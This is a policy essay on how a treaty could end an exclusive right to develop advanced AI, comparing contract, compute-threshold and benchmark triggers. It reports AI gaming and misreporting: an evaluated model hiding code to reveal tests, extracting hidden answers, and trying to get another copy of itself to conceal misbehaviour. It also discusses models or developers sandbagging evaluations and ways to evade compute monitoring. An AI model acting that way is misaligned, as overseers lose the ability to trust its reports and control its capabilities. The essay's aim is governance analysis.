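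The statement did not give the definition of AGI, and the October restructuring had made the reported profit test harder to interpret. Under that test, AGI meant the ability to generate the maximum profits due to early investors. GeekWire notes that the restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, so Microsoft's share no longer had a maximum. The contract may have kept $100 billion as a fixed figure, or the companies may have gone back to a test of ability alone. Outsiders could not tell which test the panel would apply.

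Two months later, on 27 April, the companies changed the terms again. Under the amendment OpenAI (2026) announced, Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they still normally appear on Azure first. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap.

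Because the revenue share is capped, it also has two possible ends, after 2030 or when payments reach the agreed total, whichever comes first. The companies have in effect replaced the AGI trigger with a payment total, which their accountants can calculate without an expert panel.

| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
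| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Azure's exclusivity for OpenAI's API | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's access to research IP | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Compute limits on Microsoft's AGI work with OpenAI's IP | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

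The rule on research IP and the compute limits may still apply. Willison concludes from the words "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" that the AGI clause no longer exists, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. They are right about the terms that mattered most commercially, but in the announcement those words apply only to the revenue share. The licence that continues through 2032 covers "models and products", which the October agreement treated separately from research IP. If the research IP rule survived, a finding of AGI could still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods before the end of 2030.

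AGI may also be a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Amazon. Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion in February, and The Republic reported that $35 billion of it depends on preset conditions. The Information reported that part of Amazon's contribution could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. If so, OpenAI would again gain from an early finding that it had achieved AGI, because that would release money to it.

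### Why the companies preferred dates

The companies give general reasons in the April announcement. They wanted to simplify their partnership, and they expect flexibility, certainty and "greater predictability" to help them build and run AI platforms on a large scale. They don't mention any difficulty in defining AGI or any disagreement about the panel.

Altman had been more specific in February, when, Reuters reports, he told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI was therefore not making new deals that would end when it arrived. Microsoft probably found the clause easy to concede in 2019, when AGI looked remote. States might likewise readily accept a distant trigger, then try to renegotiate it as it came closer.

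Press reports suggest a more immediate cause. The Decoder, citing The Information, says OpenAI planned to offer products on Amazon's cloud service and Microsoft feared that this would break the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves over a few weeks. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in return no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products. The Decoder puts that share at 20 per cent.

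Outside commentators have guessed at other motives, none of which concerns the AGI trigger. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, suggests that with the amendment Microsoft officially approved sales through other clouds that were already happening. She quotes two analysts at her firm, Directions on Microsoft. Wes Miller thinks the change should distract regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking customers in, and he reads it as an admission that neither company is clearly in the lead any more. David Berry sees Microsoft reducing its dependence on OpenAI as it works with Anthropic.

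Before the amendment, Reuters had pointed out that whether the revenue share continued would make a big difference to OpenAI's finances as it prepared to go public. Investors can value a payment that ends in 2030 more easily than one that ends when a panel recognises AGI. This may explain the new date, though neither company has said so.

So the contract is only limited evidence that capability triggers fail. The companies seem to have ended exclusivity because of a dispute over cloud sales, and they dropped the trigger along with it. The revenue share is better evidence, because they could have kept the panel but chose a date and a cap instead.

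### What carries over to a treaty

The contract relied on OpenAI to start the process by declaring AGI. OpenAI had the evidence about its own models and wanted the trigger to fire, so the main risk was an unjustified declaration, and a panel that checked its declarations was enough to cover that. A consortium that preferred to keep its monopoly could avoid the trigger by declaring nothing. A treaty panel, such as the expert committee in Forethought's draft, would therefore need the power to open an inquiry and examine the consortium's models without the consortium's request.

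Microsoft's shares in OpenAI may have made exclusivity easier to give up. Under the April terms, Microsoft still profits as a major shareholder from OpenAI's growth, including growth from sales through Amazon. Consortium members might likewise be less resistant to losing their exclusive right if they were entitled to part of what other developers earned afterward. But the same payments could tempt them to open development too early.

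The companies' speed in correcting their mistakes would be much harder to copy. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts the April amendment as at least the third since the start of 2025. A date is less risky for two parties who can meet and change it within weeks than for dozens of states, which could not count on amending a treaty that fast.

A mistake in a treaty could also lead to a catastrophe, which no compensation could make up for. The contract divided money and access to technology, and a company that loses those can accept something else in return, as Microsoft did in April. The contract's reported tests for AGI left out safety. The companies preferred dates because dates made their business easier to plan, but a treaty drafter has to weigh a risk of catastrophe that the companies didn't have to consider.

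Reuters draws a more general lesson from other industries. Insurers issue catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and other disasters on to investors. Vague early versions led to disputes, including a five-year legal fight after a hurricane in 2008, and issuers have since moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place. When one biotechnology company buys another, it may owe a further payment only if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. In both cases the parties can easily observe the trigger, and in the second an outside agency makes the decision.

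A treaty could copy this by choosing a trigger that outsiders can measure, or by letting a body that neither the consortium nor its would-be competitors appoint decide whether the trigger has been met. But wind speed is only a stand-in for damage, and a violent storm may miss the insured buildings. Investors who hold many bonds can absorb such errors, but a treaty's trigger has to be right the first time.

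## Training compute as the index: limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations

Of the proposed indexes, training compute is the most like the wind speed in a catastrophe bond, because people outside the project can measure it. Lawmakers and treaty drafters already use it to decide which AI models their rules cover, but none of the laws and drafts compared below uses it to decide when a restriction ends.

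### How to count operations

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) use Nvidia's H100 chip as their unit. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so sixteen of them at full speed complete about 10^22 operations in a week. The same sixteen would need two years to reach 10^24 and two thousand years to reach 10^27. Chips rarely run at full speed, so the real times are longer.

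Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before the model exists, so they limit compute as the best substitute they have. They also point out that arms control agreements often use numerical caps, which prevent disputes about wording. In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons.

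Inspectors would verify the operation count by monitoring the chips. Under MIRI's draft, states would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than sixteen H100s into declared facilities. They would update a register of these clusters every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 operations would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve it in writing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would apply to few private individuals. Barnett, who also worked on MIRI's draft, adds in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Inspectors could therefore track new chips much more easily than those already sold.

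Two treaties that specify the same number of operations can still set different limits, because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. MIRI's draft counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, which stops a developer from halving the total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) defines an operation as a 32-bit one. If inspectors converted in proportion to the number of bits, its limit of 10^24 would allow twice as many 16-bit operations as MIRI's. Read literally, the definition excludes 16-bit operations altogether, although developers commonly train in that format.

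### What each threshold does

The thresholds in laws and drafts range from 10^21 to 10^27, a factor of a million.

| Operations | Law or proposal | Effect above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti's draft treaty | Developers must show that they follow safety rules |
| 10^22 | MIRI's draft | Each run needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 | MIRI's draft | Ban on further training of models that predate the agreement |
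| 10^24 | MIRI's draft, Miotti's draft treaty and the MAGIC proposal | Ban on new training runs, with an exemption for the consortium under MAGIC |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | The model counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
| 10^26 | California's frontier AI law and a rescinded US executive order | Transparency or reporting duties for the developer |
| 10^27 | Forethought's draft treaty | Each run needs the international project's approval |

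The EU and California let developers cross their compute thresholds if they accept extra duties. If a threshold is too low or too high, some developers do unnecessary paperwork or some risky models escape scrutiny until lawmakers amend the law. The same mistake could do far more damage in a treaty that bans training above the threshold.

MIRI's draft limits training to 10^24 operations, which between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. States could not recall the models whose weights were public, so the draft limits further training on them to 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues compare the draft's limits with those of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

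Forethought sets its threshold at 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26, and the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, going from 10^26 to 10^27 takes about seventeen months. Forethought's draft, published in January 2026, would have reserved roughly the next generation of models for its project and left most existing models unrestricted. The project could also license outsiders to exceed 10^27 if they accepted oversight to verify that their models were not learning to automate AI research.

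### How a fixed threshold erodes

A kiloton is as destructive today as it was in 1974, but the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model every year because developers improve their algorithms and data. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability has historically fallen by about two-thirds each year.

Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes exactly 10^27 operations when a treaty comes into force. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, the requirement falls 243-fold in five years, to about 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly what DeepSeek used to train R1. With a sixfold improvement each year, it falls 7,776-fold, to about 1.3 × 10^23. An outsider could then reach the dangerous ability while staying far below an unchanged limit. The last column of the table below gives the time until 10^22 operations are enough.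 Sixteen H100s could complete that many in about a week, and MIRI's draft would not require them to be monitored.

| Yearly improvement | Reduction over five years | Compute needed after five years | Time until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 32× | 3.1 × 10^25 | 16.6 years |
| 3× | 243× | 4.1 × 10^24 | 10.5 years |
| 6× | 7,776× | 1.3 × 10^23 | 6.4 years |
| 10× | 100,000× | 10^22 | 5 years |
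| 20× | 3.2 million× | 3.1 × 10^20 | 3.8 years |

To keep the same abilities out of reach at the threefold rate, the parties would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year. After a little over two years, it would fall below 10^26 and rule out runs as large as those companies had completed before the treaty. The largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate, from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

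### How fast efficiency is improving

Researchers disagree on the rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it at two to six times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three more estimates between roughly three and four.

Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly later models match an ability that an earlier model already had. The median across ability levels is 16 times a year and a weighted average is about 60, though its forecast for the coming year is about 20. Such catching up matters most for an exclusive right, because outsiders would be trying to match what the consortium had already built. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar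 method and finds yearly reductions from 2 to 400 times, with a median of around 10, but calls the method quite unreliable.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites published estimates whose uncertainty ranges run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. It gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models quickly outgrow the benchmarks needed for long-term comparisons. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run.

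Somebody has to measure progress and adjust the threshold as it happens, because no schedule of yearly cuts written into the treaty could cover the range of possible erosion. Over five years, the difference between progress of 2 and 50 times a year compounds to a factor of almost ten million, and the range would still be too wide for a schedule if the fastest rates didn't last.

A compute cap might itself slow the erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more compute the larger the training run is. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the design behind current language models. Epoch AI reports that the saving from this switch grew from about 6-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Outsiders who could not train larger models would miss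 the bigger savings. But the experiments stopped at 10^18, so the conclusions for frontier models depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress comes from better training data, which outsiders could keep improving under any cap.

MIRI's answer is to restrict research on more efficient algorithms as well as training. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. An exclusive right makes research restrictions harder, because the consortium would be doing this research itself. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if MAGIC found ways to get the same ability from smaller models and published them, others could apply them to the largest models. They propose that MAGIC vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. A leak would weaken the threshold protecting the consortium's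 monopoly.

### What the count misses

Even an accurate count of training operations leaves out some of what makes a model capable. A developer can improve a finished model with further training or better prompts. MIRI's draft counts further training but not prompts, because prompts leave the model's parameters unchanged. The limit of 10^23 operations on further training of older models applies to each run, so a developer could stop just short of it and start again unless inspectors add successive runs together.

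Developers can also make a model more capable by spending more compute when they use it, as reasoning models do by working longer on each question. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a regime that monitors large training runs could miss much of the use. But if reaching dangerous ability this way took a great deal of compute, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those.

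Distillation, or copying from a larger model, also saves training compute. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the ability of the model it learned from, with 3 per cent of the training compute. At that ratio, copying a model trained with 10^27 operations would take 3 × 10^25. MIRI's definition of a training run covers only processes that change a model's parameters, so the operations a larger model uses to produce examples for a smaller one aren't counted. Forethought would give cooperative countries restricted access to its project's models, and some users might train their own models on those models' answers.

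A developer could also split a run between many small clusters. A hundred clusters of sixteen H100s, working together without loss of speed, would complete 10^24 operations in a week. Reaching 10^27 in a year would take two thousand such clusters, and their chips would cost about $1 billion at 2025 prices. MIRI's draft forbids networking chips in this way and limits the memory of unmonitored clusters, which makes it harder to train a large model across them. If these measures failed, Barnett suggests lowering the permitted cluster size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though he concedes that a competent adversary might evade the providers' checks.

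### Who may move the threshold

A fixed threshold becomes less restrictive every year, so anyone who can block a change can weaken the restriction by keeping the threshold where it is. In MIRI's draft, a technical body proposes changes, and an executive council, initially the United States and China, can veto them. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can change the threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it.

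The emergency power is useful against a sudden breakthrough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The power does little about gradual erosion, which would require lowering the threshold every year, and either country could veto each reduction. The same veto makes it hard to raise the threshold too early. The technical body would at least have evidence to show the council, because it would monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and could see how capable those models were becoming.

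Miotti's draft treaty lets an international agency adjust the threshold. Like MAGIC, the agency would research highly powerful AI systems, so it would have a stake in where it set the threshold.

Forethought's draft leaves any change to the threshold "up to Intelsat for AGI", the proposed project that would hold the exclusive right. The draft requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, but does not list changes to the threshold among them. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity that determines votes, so it could probably change the threshold alone.

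A lower threshold reserves more work for the project and its investors. As the threshold erodes, safety also requires lowering it, so for a while the project's commercial interest is consistent with safety, although the project might lower the threshold further than safety requires. The two conflict when outsiders could safely train larger models, because the project would then have to vote to raise the threshold and let in competitors. The United States might still support raising it if American companies wanted to train large models of their own.

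*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from universities, governments, companies and civil society about who should set such limits. They answered in autumn 2024 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
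| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Of the survey's 98 statements, the experts disagreed most strongly with the one that companies alone should set thresholds. They strongly agreed (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence the process. Forethought's project would belong mostly to governments, so none of the survey's options fits it exactly, but it would have the same conflict of interest as the companies because it would develop and sell AI. The survey's questions were about thresholds for additional safety measures, and none were about a monopoly or when one should end.

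The experts were close to neutral (0.28) on whether any thresholds should depend on compute, and they disagreed with one another more on this than on any other statement. They agreed (1.20) that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute even to pick out systems for closer scrutiny, while the other respondents were in favour.

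### If a model is too dangerous for others to build

Some critics of the MAGIC proposal object to exempting a consortium from the cap. They argue that if nobody knows how to build a model above the threshold safely, it does not matter who builds it, because tight security would not contain an AI that had escaped its developers' control. If the threshold is so low that crossing it is certainly harmless, they expect states to want to cross it for important projects of their own. They also think people would accept a ban without exceptions more readily than one that lets a favoured group do what is supposedly too dangerous for everyone else.

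The MAGIC proposal predates this objection but offers the basis for a reply. MAGIC would have to prove its models safe before building more capable ones, so it would first use its exemption in the gap between a cautious threshold and the point where AI becomes dangerous. In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues deliberately leave such a gap by setting the limit of 10^24 operations below the level at which they expect danger, to leave a margin for better algorithms. One closely watched developer could work in that gap with less risk than hundreds of competing ones, any of which might go too far.

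This reply works only while the consortium stays inside the gap, and nobody knows where the gap ends. The consortium would therefore need its own limit, which would rise only as evidence of safety came in. *A Narrow Path* partly meets this need by applying its ban on superintelligence to GUARD as well as to private companies. Without such a limit, the critics are right, because the exemption would let the consortium build what the treaty was meant to prevent.

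MIRI's draft addresses the critics' point about states with important projects of their own in a different way. The technical body could allow training runs above 10^24 operations for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, subject to veto by the United States and China. The exemption would depend on the system's purpose, so a state could benefit without owning or controlling the consortium.

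### Can compute end the right?

With a compute trigger, a treaty could end the exclusive right when someone completes a training run of, say, 10^28 operations. Only the consortium could lawfully do this. It could keep its monopoly by training one model after another just below the trigger, or, if its members wanted to free their own companies, it could waste 10^28 operations on a useless model. In both cases, inspectors could count the operations perfectly and still not know whether outsiders could develop AI safely.

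Compute is more useful for predicting when the right will stop working. Once someone can train a dangerous model on a few unmonitored chips, the consortium's monopoly has ended in practice, whatever the treaty provides. For an ability that takes 10^27 operations today, that could happen in four years or ten, depending on how fast efficiency improves. The right would then have ended too early unless safety research had finished first. States could use such forecasts to set dates for reviewing the treaty, although Barnett warns that governments may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it.

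Compute can therefore set the scope of an exclusive right, provided that someone can lower the threshold quickly, but a treaty needs a date or another condition, such as evidence of safety, to end the right. Miotti's draft treaty lets the agency lift the 10^24 limit once it has compelling evidence that human-level AI and superintelligence can be built and deployed safely. The wording suggests that evidence that the agency itself could do so would be enough. Lifting the limit would let every developer exceed it, including those who had not learned the agency's methods, so a drafter who borrowed this clause would have to require evidence that others could build such systems safely too.

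## Benchmark scores as the index: how soon the triggers would have fired

With a benchmark trigger, a consortium could not end its right by wasting compute on a useless model, because the model would have to do the benchmark's tasks. Past scores give some idea of how soon such a trigger would fire. Suppose a treaty had granted an exclusive right on the day a benchmark came out, lasting until some AI system scored 90 per cent on it. On three benchmarks that their makers designed to be very hard for AI, the right could have ended after five to sixteen months.

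Several companies were racing each other when they achieved these scores, and an exclusive right is supposed to stop that race. A consortium might have taken longer, or kept its results to itself. But the dates show how hard it is to choose a trigger, since the drafter has to guess how systems that don't exist yet will perform.

### Three benchmarks and a 90 per cent trigger

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI copes with unfamiliar problems, released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. Each task shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two untrained members of the public solved each task. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best AI entry in that year's competition had scored 24 per cent. Its published results list Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2 per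 cent on 9 June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5 per cent on 9 July.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the test as 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks. The model submits a short program that returns its answer. The test dates from July 2025, when Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored 2 per cent, though Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that connection failures spoiled some of its attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 per cent and GPT-5.2 Pro 31 per cent. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 39.6 per cent, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Epoch AI corrected the test in June, and in September OpenAI claimed 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

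ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a human player. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May, reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78 per cent on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent on 24 July, and Astra scored up to 99.9 per cent at the start of September.

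| Benchmark | Released | An early score | Score that would have fired the trigger | Length of the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24 March 2025 | 24% (2025 competition) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026) | 15.5 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 2% (Grok 4, July 2025) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 March 2026 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, May 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 5 months |

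The first two lengths are upper limits, since another model may have passed 90 per cent a little earlier. Claude Fable 5 came very close on both tests in June. On the corrected FrontierMath it solved 36 of the 41 secret problems, or about 88 per cent. One more correct answer would have raised its score to 90.2 per cent and ended the right almost three months sooner.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so abruptly that a drafter would have had little warning, so a score near zero does not mean that the trigger is years away. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more actions than people even when they won, but found that once a frontier model learns how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

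### The software around the model

A model needs software, called a harness, to pass it each new state of the game and carry out its moves. The harness also determines how much of its earlier work the model can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

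| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra would have ended the exclusive right at every level of effort when tested with the Provider Adapter, but at no level when tested with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Much of the press, including TNW, had compared Astra's adapter score with the 7.8 per cent that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness.

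OpenAI had already challenged the test conditions in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that developers may use general settings available to every customer, but not a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. That rule would be hard to apply to a consortium with no customers.

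ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare providers on equal terms. Under a treaty that allows only one developer, there are no other providers to compare, and the parties need to know what the system can do at its best, which is a reason to prefer the adapter. But the score would then depend on how much work the consortium put into its own software, and a consortium that wanted to stay below 90 per cent could leave the software unfinished.

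Five more models had scored above 96 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 by 17 November 2026, when ARC Prize recorded 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. ARC Prize publishes one headline figure per model, and Astra's matches its adapter score. If the other figures are also adapter scores, a trigger that required the Standard harness may still not have fired.

### How METR scored cheating

A drafter could instead use METR's time horizon, which has no maximum. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

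When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

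| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval | Does a 40-hour trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – | Yes |

If a model finds its way into hidden files and copies the answer, counting the attempt as a failure can understate the risk, because getting into the files is a skill that may itself be dangerous. Counting it as a success overstates what the model can do, because copying an answer doesn't show that the model could have done the work. If METR leaves such attempts out, it has no results at all for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

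A treaty would also have to specify whether the trigger depends on the best estimate or the lower end of the interval. The best estimate of 71 hours is well over 40, but the lower end is only 13, so the trigger would not fire if states wanted to be reasonably sure. METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Its longest tasks take a person about a day, so any estimate of 40 hours or more is an extrapolation.

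METR thinks its prompts and instructions may influence how often a model cheats. If cheating counts as failure, whoever writes the instructions could change the result, even without meaning to.

The findings also show why a high score is weak evidence of safety. GPT-5.6 would have ended the exclusive right under the ARC-AGI-2 trigger on 9 July, two weeks after METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR did not think the model was capable of fully automated AI research, so ending the right then might not have been catastrophic. But other developers would have been free to build more powerful models before anyone knew how to prevent this behaviour.

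### Errors in the test

According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, came out on 12 June and addressed errors in 42 per cent of the whole set. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

Epoch AI scored models on 48 of the problems. If the old version marked every correct answer to those 19 problems as wrong, a model that answered all 48 correctly would have scored little more than 60 per cent. Some of the errors may have had less effect, but just five problems on which no model could score would have put 90 per cent out of reach. The exclusive right would then have continued, however capable AI became, until someone found the mistakes.

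The correction raised scores substantially. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 per cent on the old version, and The Aggregate Digest (2026) lists it at 58.5 per cent on the new one. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35 per cent before and 72.5 per cent after, though it cautions that the figures come from different reports with wide margins of error. The highest old score in its comparison is 48 per cent, so a treaty with a 50 per cent trigger would have ended the exclusive right because of the correction alone.

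Epoch AI had also changed the test in smaller ways. In November 2025 it gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text they read and write) because more and more models were running out. Two months later it re-graded one problem after finding a fault in its grading software, and retested the better models on another problem whose wording was wrong. These repairs were sensible for a research tool, but if a monopoly depended on the score, the side that lost by a repair would have reason to contest it.

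States could freeze the test when they sign the treaty, but then they would have to keep its errors. If they let somebody correct it, whoever does so could change when the right ends. Digital Applied reports that early human checks suggested errors in only about one problem in twenty, so it took AI to find most of them. Under an exclusive right, the consortium's own model might be the best tool available for checking the test.

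### How a developer or outsider can raise a score

A developer can also improve a score by training its model on similar problems, or by seeing the problems in advance. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, including 28 of the 48 scored problems in the original Tier 4 and their solutions. According to Digital Applied, OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on them, and several mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about its funding or access.

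OpenAI has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20 so that it can compare the results. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 withheld. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the first group and 55 per cent of the second. Access therefore does not seem to have helped on Tier 4. On the easier tiers, OpenAI has all the problems but lacks some of the solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the others, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found neither this difference nor the model's Tier 4 difference statistically significant. With only 20 withheld problems, the Tier 4 comparison would reveal a large advantage from access but could easily miss a modest one.

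OpenAI has had a similar concern about its own tests of hacking ability. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Earlier exposure to those flaws might have affected the results, so OpenAI also built a version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. New test material reduces the problem, but somebody has to keep supplying it for as long as the exclusive right lasts.

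The companies shut out of frontier development by an exclusive right would gain most from a high score, and they might not need a new model to get one. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, says that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the company's harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. If that is right, outsiders could fire a trigger by writing better software for an existing model, without breaking the ban on training. A treaty could prevent this by counting only the consortium's submissions, but the consortium would then control the score.

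### How a low score can hide ability

A consortium that wanted to keep its monopoly could get a low score without altering its model. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent at maximum effort and 17.5 per cent at low effort. The consortium could choose the lower setting or limit how much the model writes before answering. It could also train the model to score below its ability, which would be harder for outsiders to detect. Evaluators would need to run the model themselves at its most expensive settings, and be allowed to train it further on similar tasks, which might reveal hidden ability.

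A model might also underperform without being told to by its developer, if it recognised that it was being tested and had learned to behave differently in tests. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

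This is evidence that a model can recognise a test and hide what it has done. The cheating that METR reports was meant to raise the score, so it is not evidence of deliberate underperformance, but a model that can recognise a test could also fail it on purpose. METR warns that it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

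METR could read the model's written reasoning, and it credits OpenAI with not training the model to make that reasoning look better. A consortium could start training its models that way, and an evaluator would then be less likely to see why a model had failed. An unexpectedly low score might still look suspicious beside earlier progress, but the consortium could answer that progress had slowed because it no longer had competitors.

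### Secret and unsolved problems

Benchmark makers usually try to prevent training on the test by keeping the tasks secret. ARC Prize, for example, reports record scores only on tasks that it does not publish. But an evaluator who tests a company's model over the internet has to send the company the tasks. When Epoch AI tested an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it avoided this by running the model on another company's machines. It could not do the same if the consortium kept its model's weights to itself, unless the consortium let evaluators into its own facility.

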